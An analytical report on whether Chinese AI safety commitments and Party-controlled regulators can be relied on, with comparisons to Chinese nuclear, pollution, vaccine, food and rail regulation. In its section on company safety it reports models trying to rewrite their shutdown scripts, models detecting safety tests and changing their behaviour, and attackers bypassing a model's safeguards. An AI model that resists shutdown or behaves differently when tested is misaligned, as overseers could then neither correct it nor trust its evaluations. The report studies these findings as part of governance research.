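Some collections of statements are selective by design. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathers statements that show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and such an agreement would need China. The memo's quotations can be accurate and still give a false impression, because it was never meant to include unpromising signals.

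The number of quotations is also a poor guide. In the earlier example, one speech raised the analyst's estimate from 50% to 53%. Ten independent speeches of the same kind would raise it from 50% to about 76%. But Chinese officials repeat Xi's phrases because they are supposed to, so ten speeches using the same words may provide little more evidence than one.

The analysts have their own interests. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group, and its staff contributed to the tests that accompanied the Shanghai framework. It also runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks, and has briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, on its annual survey of the field. It therefore helps produce some of the progress it reports. This gives it knowledge that few outsiders have,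 but also good reasons not to offend Chinese officials or conclude that the whole effort is hollow.

The sceptics are not neutral either. The China Media Project specialises in propaganda and censorship, so it is good at finding them. The SCSP is interested in competition with China, so it naturally interprets what it sees as rivalry. This does not mean that any of them is wrong, but it helps to predict the direction in which each is likely to err.

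The analysts are also not all independent of one another. Karson Elmgren, who made the trip to China, and Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the paper on restraint, both worked on the CnAISDA study with Singer. Colville points out that two of the scientists who helped with the filing standard had co-written a paper with Singer and Sheehan. Because the field is so small, three reports that agree may be based on the same few conversations.

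## Do Chinese AI companies act on safety commitments?

Companies' safety promises are easier to check than a government's, because anyone can see whether a developer has published test results with a model. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised, among other things, to test their most advanced models for severe risks and to be open about those models' abilities and limits. By mid-September 2026, nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results for 31 of their 857 models. That autumn, several of them tightened how they release models, although no Chinese rule clearly required this.

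### What the companies signed

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and 14 other companies signed the AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under MIIT's guidance. CAICT, the ministry's testing body, announced them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the text with the commitments that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Parts of the wording are identical, and Singer thinks the Chinese drafters modelled their text on the Seoul commitments. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, though the organisers had approached others.

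The Chinese version leaves out the core of the Seoul commitments, which was a promise by companies to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model posed one. The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure security and added a line on open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on internet platforms, and that red lines of this kind might have seemed too restrictive.

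The ministry's backing gives the pledges more weight than "voluntary" implies. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, which later became a foundation for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably expect its pledge to lead to a rule too, but two years later no rule requires tests for severe dangers.

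In July 2025, companies repeated the commitments in Shanghai, this time under the name of CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers noted that some important companies were missing, most notably DeepSeek. It is unclear why DeepSeek did not take part.

### Promise by promise

| Promise | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
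|---|---|
| Test models for severe dangers | Some tests, but few published results that name the model |
| Disclose abilities and limits | Safety results for 3.6% of releases by nine developers |
| Give someone in the company responsibility for safety | A new safety department at ByteDance and an ethics committee at DeepSeek |
| Protect data and infrastructure | Little that outsiders can check |
| Take precautions with open-source models | A DeepSeek policy from December 2026 |
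| Support research on the risks | More Chinese papers, with research groups concentrated at universities |

Testing is hard to judge even when a state body does it. CAICT runs safety tests with the alliance's help. It anonymises most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a newsletter issue that translates a CAICT report, so customers usually cannot tell whose models it has rated as high risk.

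The evidence on research is more encouraging, though it mostly concerns universities. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the stricter Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it described compliance elsewhere as only "patchy".

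### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, provides the broadest evidence on disclosure. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for a published safety result that it could match to each specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes Reuters' story on the study and gives the main figures.

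The researchers found a matching result for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of these results were available by launch day, and the other 22 came later. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the model in question.

If a test result arrives after release, the company can still fix a hosted chatbot, but the result may be useless for an open-weight model because people have already downloaded the weights.

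The 3.6% figure counts minor variants and flagship models equally and covers a period that began almost four years before the companies signed the pledges, so it is not a compliance rate. If half of the 857 models came out before December 2024 and all 31 results came later, the rate since the pledges would be about 7%, which is still very low for companies that had promised transparency.

### What silence shows

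SemiAnalysis counted publications, but companies can test without publishing. They certainly run some unpublished tests, because the filing requires them to check a chatbot's content before launch. There are also signs of more serious testing. In September 2025 Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its systems for frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and date are unknown.

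Digitimes also cited experts who said Chinese companies keep such results to themselves because the authorities are watchful about AI risks and because publicizing a danger in their own products may damage the market's confidence. American companies have the opposite incentive, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish risk assessments partly to raise money.

Companies' silence about safety testing is good evidence that they have neglected their promise of openness, at least towards the public, though they may have told officials more. The silence is much weaker evidence that they don't test their models. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested, and a company with a bad result has good reason not to publish it.

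Publishing safety scores would not settle the matter either, because a reassuring score may describe only how a model behaves during testing. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, which placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Several Chinese models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this "evaluation awareness".

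### What outside testers found

Concordia AI tests models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its *AI Safety in China* announced two sets of results in 2026. The first, in May, covered the first quarter. Models had become better at refusing to help people do harm, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Loss of control covers dangers that arise from a model's own conduct, such as resisting shutdown.

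One likely reason is that companies have long experience training models to refuse certain requests. Chinese developers do this for every chatbot they file with regulators, and customers notice when a model fails to refuse. By contrast, nobody requires developers to show that their models will not resist being switched off.

In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with the May finding, because risk can rise while safeguards improve if models' abilities grow faster. Part of the jump may also come from changes in the tests, since Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform three weeks earlier. Both results describe frontier models as a group, so they don't show how any particular Chinese company performed.

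Individual models can do much worse than the trend. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that even low-skill attackers could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards almost every time.

DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI to assess a newer version of the same model, and the assessment was published on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% with them off. The 40% figure matters more for anyone who downloads the weights, since the filters run on DeepSeek's servers and aren't included in the download. DeepSeek chose the assessor, which is a reason for caution, but the published results were unfavorable to the company.

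### Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance

Concordia AI reported in a September brief that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October, it reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber abilities in Kimi. None of the three companies is known to have acted on a regulator's order. Their motives are hard to establish because each company had several reasons to make its change.

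*Z.ai.* A staged release lets a company watch for trouble before it widens access, which is a sensible precaution with a stronger model, but it can also be good business. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, notes that Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and plans to list in Shanghai as well. Shareholders want paying customers, and a company has more to sell if it does not give everything away on the first day. The government may also have had an influence, since the Ministry of Commerce had been talking to Z.ai since the summer about limiting foreign access to advanced models.

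Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, probably posed a real danger. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reported that a joint American and British evaluation found it roughly equal to the best US models of six months earlier. But the release had also alarmed politicians in Washington, and Trivium China expected growing US restrictions on Chinese models. A company that wants to keep its foreign users has a commercial reason to make its model look less like a weapon. Safety concerns and commercial interest would both have favored Moonshot's decision, so the decision alone is not enough to tell which was stronger.

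Regulators had warned ByteDance about unlabelled content in April and pressed it over harm to children during the summer, so their pressure is the most natural explanation for its new department. The department would also fulfil the 2024 promise to organise for safety. Its importance depends on whether it can stop a product that the rest of the company wants to launch, and there is no public case of it doing so.

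### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and requires a separate approval for open weights. DeepSeek repeated that it would keep publishing weights. Before any open release, though, its testers must examine the model without the filters that run on its servers (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). That is the right test, given the gap between 12% and 40%.

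The testers then place the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

| Tier | Compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
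| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | The L2 conditions, and a documented safety margin short of the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also promises a model card, a short public description of the model, with every general-purpose release. If DeepSeek keeps that promise and includes test results, a future count like SemiAnalysis's will produce a different result.

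DeepSeek did not sign the 2025 renewal of its pledge, but it has now published something much more specific than the pledge it originally signed, so whether it signed was evidently a poor guide to what it would do.

One weakness of the policy is that its tiers are relative to models already available. If a rival publishes a model that is quite good at breaking into networks, a DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at it falls into L1, where the policy does not call for the red-line analysis. If several developers followed the same rule, each L2 release would allow all of them to release more capable models under L1. DeepSeek could reply that a second model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. This argument is reasonable for one model, but it weakens as releases accumulate, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the newer model may be cheaper or easier to misuse.

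The strictest tier, L3, may also rarely apply for now. Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, trailed the American frontier by about six months. As long as DeepSeek is in a similar position, few of its models will reach L3, so its promise to hold back L3 models barely restricts the company. If DeepSeek catches up, whether it keeps the promise will be much better evidence of its commitment to safety.

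Nobody outside DeepSeek checks the tiers. The company records the safety margin internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, the product team and safety staff, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. 刘 doubts that a company will follow its own rules once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The causes are easier to separate here than in the other three cases. The ethics rules of spring 2026 require companies to set up review committees, so regulation probably accounts for DeepSeek's committee. No known Chinese rule required the tiers or the tests without filters, so those seem more likely to have been the company's own choice. Concordia AI's assessment gave DeepSeek a concrete reason to worry, and the Shanghai framework contained red lines it could borrow. European law may also have played a part, since the EU's AI Act uses the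 term "systemic risk" and the EU's code of practice for large models names almost the same four dangers.

DeepSeek has responded to its regulatory environment before. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that in September 2025, as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry, the company explained how it filters training data and warned users about false answers and abuse.

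### Could a shortage of chips explain the caution?

American chip controls were holding Chinese developers back during the same months. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing the chip controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Almost every AI researcher Lawfare's writers met in China complained of having too little computing power to train and run models.

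A delay that looks like caution may therefore result from a shortage of chips. A company's handling of the model's weights can help distinguish some of these cases. Running a chatbot for millions of people takes many chips, while uploading a file of weights takes almost none. A company that was only short of chips would open its hosted service slowly and publish the weights at once, so that others could run the model on their own machines. If it offers the hosted service but withholds the weights, a chip shortage is a poor explanation, and the company is more likely to be worried about safety, sales or the government.

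By this reasoning, a chip shortage could explain a gradual launch such as GLM-5.3's, depending on which came first, but it does not explain Moonshot's limits on cyber abilities or DeepSeek's separate approval for weights. A shortage may even discourage companies from withholding weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train their next model with the chips they have, which makes open release attractive.

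### What a regulator loses when the weights are public

Correction orders and suspensions affect only the copies a company controls, so they are much less effective once the weights are public. Research from May 2026 showed that users can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and easily, according to Lawfare. Regulators can still pursue a company in China that runs an altered model as a public service, but they will have much more trouble finding someone who runs it on a private machine, and they mostly cannot act against someone abroad.

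Beijing has good reasons not to make checks on open models too strict before they are uploaded. These models bring business to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American rivals. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they help China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. It predicts that Beijing may settle on graded rules, with stricter control of riskier models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) judged that state support had contributed substantially to the success of these models, but saw no guarantee that the support would last.

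### What the export controls change

The AI export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would give the government a say before a company uploads a model. In July, the Ministry of Commerce and the planning agency had decided nothing but were discussing options that ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*.

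The quick registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that the controls will be relatively light, and Concordia AI wrote that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Still, developers that once decided alone whether to publish now have to deal with a ministry first, which gives officials a procedure for stopping a dangerous release if they want to.

It is unclear whether they would use it that way. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor could not tell whether the talks came from concern about AI systems or from fear that Chinese technology would leak abroad. The two aims lead to different decisions. An official worried about leaks would hold back a highly capable but harmless model and might approve a mediocre one that helps people attack hospitals, while an official worried about safety would do the reverse.

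Strict controls would also have a drawback for safety. Foreign researchers can examine Chinese models closely, with or without the developer's help, because they can download them. If Beijing kept the strongest weights at home, foreign misuse would be harder, but outsiders would depend more on what the companies choose to publish.

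## How have state regulators done in China's other hazardous industries?

None of China's safety regulators is independent of the Communist Party, so the best evidence on how state-backed oversight of AI might work comes from dangerous industries the same state has regulated for decades. The state's record in these industries varies widely. No Chinese nuclear power plant has had a serious accident, and people's average exposure to fine-particle air pollution fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017. But in 2018 a large vaccine maker was found to have faked its production records for four years.

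### Who licenses a nuclear reactor

The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) dates from 1984. According to Andrews-Speed's *Nuclear Power in China* (2023), it began under the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees the industry, and moved in 1998 to the environmental agency that is now the Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The NNSA has six regional offices, and its head is a vice minister.

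The economic agencies decide how many reactors China builds. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration draw up the plans, and they and the State Council must approve each plant. The NNSA decides whether a plant is safe enough, in three steps:

1. It reviews the site before the company commits to it.
2. It issues a construction licence before building starts.
3. It issues an operating licence before the company loads any fuel.

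Regulators therefore make two safety decisions about a reactor before anyone builds it, whereas an AI developer files its chatbot after training the model. The nuclear regulator is also separate from MIIT, the ministry that promotes the nuclear industry and includes the China Atomic Energy Authority. MIIT also supervises the AI testing body CAICT.

The NNSA oversees few companies. In 2022 two state-owned groups, China National Nuclear Corporation and China General Nuclear Power Group, ran about 50 of the country's 56 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

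### The pause after Fukushima

Beijing sacrificed nuclear growth for safety after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Within days, the State Council stopped approving new plants and ordered inspections of all those running or under construction, which took nine months. Construction restarted on the coast in late 2012, but the government shelved its plans for inland plants and cut its 2020 capacity target from 80 gigawatts to 58, which China still missed.

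Beijing did all this after an accident in another country, which is some evidence that a foreign AI disaster could be enough to make it act. But nuclear plants supplied only about 2% of China's electricity at the time, so the pause did far less economic damage than halting AI development would do now.

The government also spent money on the regulator. Between 2010 and 2016 the NNSA's staff, including its regional offices and technical centre, grew from 321 to 1,016, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016). Its budget for nuclear and radiation safety quadrupled to 45 million yuan (about $7 million). But the number of operating reactors rose from 10 to 32, so the regulator had about 32 people per reactor in both 2010 and 2016.

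The NNSA has since struggled to keep up. In *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, Lam, Cheung and colleagues give figures that work out at about 24 staff per operating reactor in China around 2020, compared with 30 in the United States. They estimated that the NNSA needed 2.2 times as many staff as it had, based on an American guideline of 40 staff per reactor and including reactors under construction.

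China had licensed 65 reactors to operate by August 2026 and expects to have nearly 100 by 2030, according to Global Times' *China's environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026). The government approved eight more that summer, according to China Daily's *8 new nuclear reactors given full approval* (2026). Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) reports that the industry can build up to 50 reactors at once. In October it emerged that the environment ministry had created separate departments to supervise the construction and the operation of plants. The new departments should help if the ministry can staff them with experienced people.

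### What foreign reviewers check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) in 2010, 2016 and 2025. According to the IAEA (2025), the latest review team of 24 people spent 12 days interviewing officials and watching inspectors work at seven sites, including a power plant and a hospital. Its leader, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted". The team also advised the 41-year-old regulator to document how it plans inspections and to set up a full programme for overseeing safety culture, both fairly basic practices.

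The reviewers also called the regulator "independent", but in a narrow sense. In 2016 they urged China to write the NNSA's independence into law, meaning its separation from bodies whose interests "could unduly influence its decision-making". A regulator can meet that test by being separate from the companies and ministries that build reactors, even if its leaders answer to the Party. In 2017 China passed a Nuclear Safety Law that lists independent regulation among its principles.

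China invites these teams and knows when they are coming. The IAEA (2010) described its first review as "not an inspection, nor an audit". Other IAEA teams review how individual plants are run, but the IAEA says these visits do not replace a full assessment of a plant's safety. *IAEA Team Completes China Advisory Mission* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) describes a 2017 mission that reviewed how China guards its nuclear material and visited one power plant. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, also compares Chinese plants with foreign ones. Outsiders therefore see much of China's nuclear industry, but only by invitation, and they cannot close a plant.

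### The nuclear safety record

The international scale for nuclear events runs from 0 to 7, and China has had no events at level 4 or above, the levels that count as accidents. Andrews-Speed reports events at levels 1 and 2, while Lam and colleagues list only events at levels 0 and 1.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because serious accidents are rare even at badly regulated plants. China's safety standard for existing reactors allows a chance of core damage of at most one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Suppose the true risk were ten times that limit, or one in 1,000. Over the past decade China has run about 50 reactors on average, which makes 500 reactor-years. The chance of seeing no core damage in that time would still be

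(1 − 1/1,000)^500 ≈ 61%.

A regulator that was failing badly would therefore probably have a clean record too.

Small failures are more informative because there are more of them. The government acknowledged 16 safety failures in 2016 that resulted from human error, including staff "pressing the wrong buttons". Andrews-Speed describes a political culture that seems to let plant managers ignore inspectors' requirements and discourages technicians from reporting faults. He bases this partly on anecdotes, but Lam and colleagues also found weak safety culture and too little transparency in their study of whether China's response to Fukushima was "genuine or rhetoric". They nevertheless credited China with good reactor designs and real safety improvements.

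A problem at the Taishan nuclear plant in June 2021 involved damage to fewer than 0.01% of its fuel rods, far below the 0.25% that the design allows for. But the public first learned of it from American news reports.

### Air pollution, 2013 to 2017

Air pollution comes from millions of chimneys, boilers and exhaust pipes, and China left most of the job of controlling it to local governments. For years those governments also reported the readings that Beijing used to judge them. *Effortless Perfection* (Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang, 2014) examined the pollution figures that Chinese cities reported from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities reported suspiciously few days just over the limit for a "blue-sky day".

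In September 2013 the State Council issued a five-year plan with pollution targets for the provinces. Some local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces, protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into monitoring equipment so that it would sample cleaner air, and a court later sent them to prison.

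Beijing dealt with the problem partly by taking air-quality monitoring away from the local officials whose performance it measured. Automatic stations began to send readings straight to the central government, which had taken over more than 1,400 of them from local authorities by the end of 2016. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic. The earlier figures had evidently been too low, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

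Beijing also sent its own inspectors, starting with a trial in Hebei in January 2016. Each team was led by an official of ministerial rank and spent about a month in a province. The teams took complaints directly from residents and questioned local Party leaders as well as environmental officials. By the end of 2017 they had visited every mainland province, and the authorities had disciplined more than 18,000 people.

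Zhang Qiang and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers of Improved PM2.5 Air Quality in China from 2013 to 2017*, estimated that average exposure to fine particles fell 32%, from 61.8 to 42.0 micrograms per cubic metre. They attributed most of the fall to stricter emission standards, better industrial boilers, factory closures and cleaner household fuel. Satellite measurements, which local officials cannot tamper with, also showed a large decline.

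In the 74 cities that China monitored from the start, average PM2.5 fell from 72 micrograms per cubic meter in 2013 to 55 in 2015 and 47 in 2017, so about two thirds of the decline came before the first inspection team arrived. Clear targets and readings that officials could no longer easily fake probably did more to reduce pollution than the inspections did, though inspections may have kept the decline going.

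The campaign also went too far in places. In the winter of 2017, officials in northern China banned coal heating before gas was available, leaving some homes and schools cold.

Outsiders also helped. The US embassy in Beijing had been publishing hourly air-quality readings since 2008, which made inaccurate official figures harder to believe. UC Santa Barbara's *The Real Influencers* describes an experiment with a Chinese environmental group that rates how openly local governments report on pollution. Half of the 50 governments in the study knew the group was rating them, and they complied better with Beijing's disclosure rules over the next three years. The central government tolerates the group because it also wants to know what local officials are hiding.

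### The Changsheng vaccine case

In July 2018 the national drug regulator made an unannounced visit to Changchun Changsheng, a leading maker of rabies vaccine, after a tip from an insider. It found that the company had falsified its production records, and investigators traced the practice back to 2014.

Changsheng had also sold about 250,000 doses of a substandard vaccine that protects infants against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Regulators had known about that batch since late 2017, but the provincial drug office didn't fine the company until July 2018, and then just 3.4 million yuan (about $500,000).

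The government acted quickly once parents across the country were angry. Xi Jinping called the company's conduct "vile". By October regulators had fined Changsheng 9.1 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion), police had arrested its chairwoman, and the Party had removed a vice governor and several senior drug regulators. In 2019 the legislature passed a separate law on vaccines. It requires companies to make each dose traceable from factory to patient and to carry insurance, and it allows fines of up to 50 times the value of fake vaccines.

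The case also shows the limits of outside inspection. The World Health Organization had approved China's system of vaccine regulation in 2011 and again in 2014, the year the falsification began. Its experts assessed whether the regulator had suitable rules, staff and procedures. A regulator can have all of these and still be deceived by a company that falsifies its records, particularly if inspectors rely mostly on reading them. AI regulators face the same risk because they review developers' own safety tests.

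### Party inspections and food safety

Food is harder to police than vaccines because there are so many farms, factories and restaurants. Beijing has kept reorganising the agencies responsible. According to *Impacts of Food Adulteration and Contamination*, the China Food and Drug Administration took over supervision of most of the supply chain in 2013, and the State Administration for Market Regulation absorbed that agency in 2018.

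Since 2002, Beijing has formally told food safety inspectors to concentrate on the riskiest businesses. In *Carrying the black pot*, Wang, Demeritt and Rothstein (2023) interviewed 36 officials and food business operators and found that inspectors had applied the policy unevenly. Their superiors also demanded zero tolerance of incidents and held them strictly accountable for any that occurred. The title is a Chinese idiom for taking the blame. An inspector who fears blame has little reason to skip low-risk noodle shops and spend more time at high-risk factories.

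*The Chinese Communist Party and regulatory transparency in China's food industry* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the Party could succeed where ordinary government failed. It uses archived web pages from local food regulators in 298 of China's 333 prefectures between 2008 and 2017. Each website gets one point for each of four features: a blacklist of offending companies, a way for the public to report problems, recent test results, and articles about food safety.

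They then compared two interventions. In 2013 and 2014 the Party's discipline commission inspected every province, looking at officials' general conduct rather than food safety. The State Council had provincial food safety commissions set up, mostly between 2010 and 2016. They found that scores rose by 1.74 points out of 4 after a Party inspection and stayed higher for at least four years, while the food commissions made no detectable difference.

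The first result is much less secure than it looks. The researchers left out each prefecture's data for the year of its inspection, so their 2013 data cover only prefectures not yet inspected, and their 2014 data cover only prefectures already inspected. They can't compare the two groups in any year, so anything else that changed nationwide could look like an effect of the inspections. The estimate of 1.74 also almost exactly equals the whole rise in the average score over the decade, from 1.83 to 3.56, and that rise was gradual, with no jump in 2014.

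The finding about the food commissions is more reliable because provinces set them up in different years. It suggests that creating another committee did little to make regulators more open. A regulator can run an informative website and still miss contaminated milk, so neither finding shows whether food became safer.

The Party has tried to give local Party and government leaders a personal stake in food safety by making them share responsibility for it, under rules summarised in Ecolex's *Provisions on the Food Safety Responsibility System* (2019). National leaders also have reasons to care. A survey-based study covered in Food Safety News' *Study shows food safety problems impact trust in government* (2022) found that food incidents damage trust in the national government more than in local ones. Xi has warned that failure on food could threaten the Party's legitimacy, according to the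 Lowy Institute's *China's food safety crises*. But the same article reports that elite Party leaders get organic food from a separate supply chain, so they don't depend on the one they regulate.

### A ministry that inspected its own railways

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. A badly designed signalling system had failed after a lightning strike. The Ministry of Railways had built the line. It also ran the trains and was responsible for their safety, while pushing to expand the network as fast as possible.

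Workers buried part of the wreckage within a day, and furious posts spread across Chinese social media. The State Council suspended approvals of new railway lines, lowered train speeds and published an investigation that blamed the railway ministry's management. In 2013 the legislature abolished the ministry. A state company took over running the trains, and a new railway administration under the transport ministry became responsible for safety.

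Like the NNSA's move in 1998, that reform separated the safety regulator from the operators without making it any more independent of the Party.

### Five conditions compared

The cases differ on five conditions that could affect how well a state regulator performs.

| Industry | Few operators | Measurable hazard | Visible accidents | Outside inspection | Leaders' personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
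| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes, radiation | Large ones | Regular, by invitation | High |
| Air pollution | No | Yes, hourly readings | Yes, smog | Satellites, embassy monitor, a Chinese NGO | High; leaders breathe the same air |
| Vaccines | Dozens | Partly; records can be faked | Often delayed | Reviews of the regulator | High once parents protest |
| Food | No | Only by sampling | Often delayed | Little | Mixed; leaders have their own supply |
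| High-speed rail | One | Mostly | Yes | Little | High after a crash |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Poorly | Some | Foreign tests of open-weight models | Mixed |

Having few operators makes a regulator's job easier, but air quality improved despite the many polluters. Measurement seems to matter more. Instruments can measure both radiation and smog, and progress on smog became convincing once Beijing controlled the instruments. Changsheng got away with fraud for four years because regulators relied on its paperwork. This is a reasonable but untested guess, since it draws on only five industries and the conditions were chosen after the outcomes were known.

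Public anger also preceded most of the reforms. Smog, faulty vaccines and the Wenzhou train crash all embarrassed the leadership before it acted. Only in nuclear power was an accident abroad, at Fukushima in Japan, enough to prompt reform.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few operators while models are in training. Perhaps ten Chinese companies build models near the frontier, and a regulator could station staff at each of them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, however, anyone can download them, and the operators are no longer limited to those few companies.

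AI compares worst with these industries in how well its hazards can be measured. A radiation monitor at a plant gives the same reading whether or not its operator wants to pass, but the result of an AI test varies with the tester, and sometimes with whether the model detects that it is being tested. Regulators could still copy what Beijing did with air pollution and run the tests themselves instead of accepting developers' results. That would prevent fraud, but regulators would still not know how to measure dangers that nobody yet knows how to trigger in a test.

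A cyberattack that blacked out a city would be obvious, but investigators might take months to establish that an AI system had caused it, and a model's misbehaviour inside a laboratory might never come to light. Nuclear regulators learn from minor events because operators report them on a common scale. China has no comparable public record of near misses at AI companies, so its regulators may have to learn from a large accident.

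No foreign team is known to review the CAC's work or visit Chinese AI laboratories as the IAEA visits reactors. Foreign testers can't examine unreleased models, but they can examine open-weight ones without permission, whereas the IAEA needs China's permission to inspect a nuclear power plant there.

*Leaders' personal stake.* Xi has publicly backed AI safety, as he did nuclear safety. He presented a national nuclear safety strategy at a summit in The Hague in March 2014, according to a government white paper carried by China Daily. If an AI system escaped human control, Chinese leaders could not arrange a separate, safer supply of AI for themselves. But the success of Chinese AI also matters far more to them than any particular reactor ever did. Coal plants could make up the missing electricity when the nuclear programme paused in 2011, but leaders who expect AI to decide which country is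 strongest may see no substitute for it.

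## Can a regulator that answers to the Party be relied on for safety?

If China's leaders see no substitute for AI, a regulator that answers to them may be weakest when the danger is greatest. Party control makes a regulator about as strict as the leadership wants at the time, which can still mean good safety regulation, as the nuclear industry shows. Other checks could partly make up for this weakness, but for frontier AI in China, most are missing or exist only in drafts.

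### What reliability requires

A regulator is **reliable** for safety if it detects dangerous models, acts against them even when doing so seriously harms the country's other interests, and keeps doing both when the leadership's priorities change. It is **independent** if the leadership cannot overrule its decisions or dismiss its officials for making them.

Independence mostly helps a regulator act on the dangers it detects and keep doing so. Suppose a regulator detects 90% of dangerous models but, for political reasons, acts on only 30% of those. It stops 27% of all dangerous models, and full independence could raise that to 90%. A regulator that detects only 30% cannot stop more than 30%, however independent it is. China has no known public body that both tests frontier models and has the power to block them, so weak detection may currently limit its regulators as much as politics does.

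Even a small yearly risk that the leadership will change its priorities becomes large over a decade. If the leadership has a 10% chance each year of abandoning strict rules, the chance that the rules last ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

### The argument against reliance

The argument that nobody should rely on a Party-controlled regulator has five premises:

1. China's AI regulators answer to the Party leadership, which can overrule them.
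2. The leadership has other goals, such as growth and technological strength, that sometimes conflict with safety.
3. When they conflict, a regulator that answers to the leadership will give way.
4. The conflict will be sharpest over the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous.
5. Nothing outside the regulator can make up for its lack of independence.

Almost no one disputes that the regulators answer to the Party. Asia Society notes that Zhuang Rongwen, who has run the CAC since 2018, also directs the general office of the Party commission above it. An official in his position could hardly defy the leadership over an important model. But the leadership presumably never hears about most of the filings the CAC handles, so it cannot overrule the CAC's decisions on them.

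The Party also has goals that compete with safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how the AI race affects regulation, argues that Party leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival and then "pare back any restraint that might slow deployment". "Any restraint" is an overstatement, because the leadership kept the filing requirement while Chinese companies were struggling to catch up with ChatGPT.

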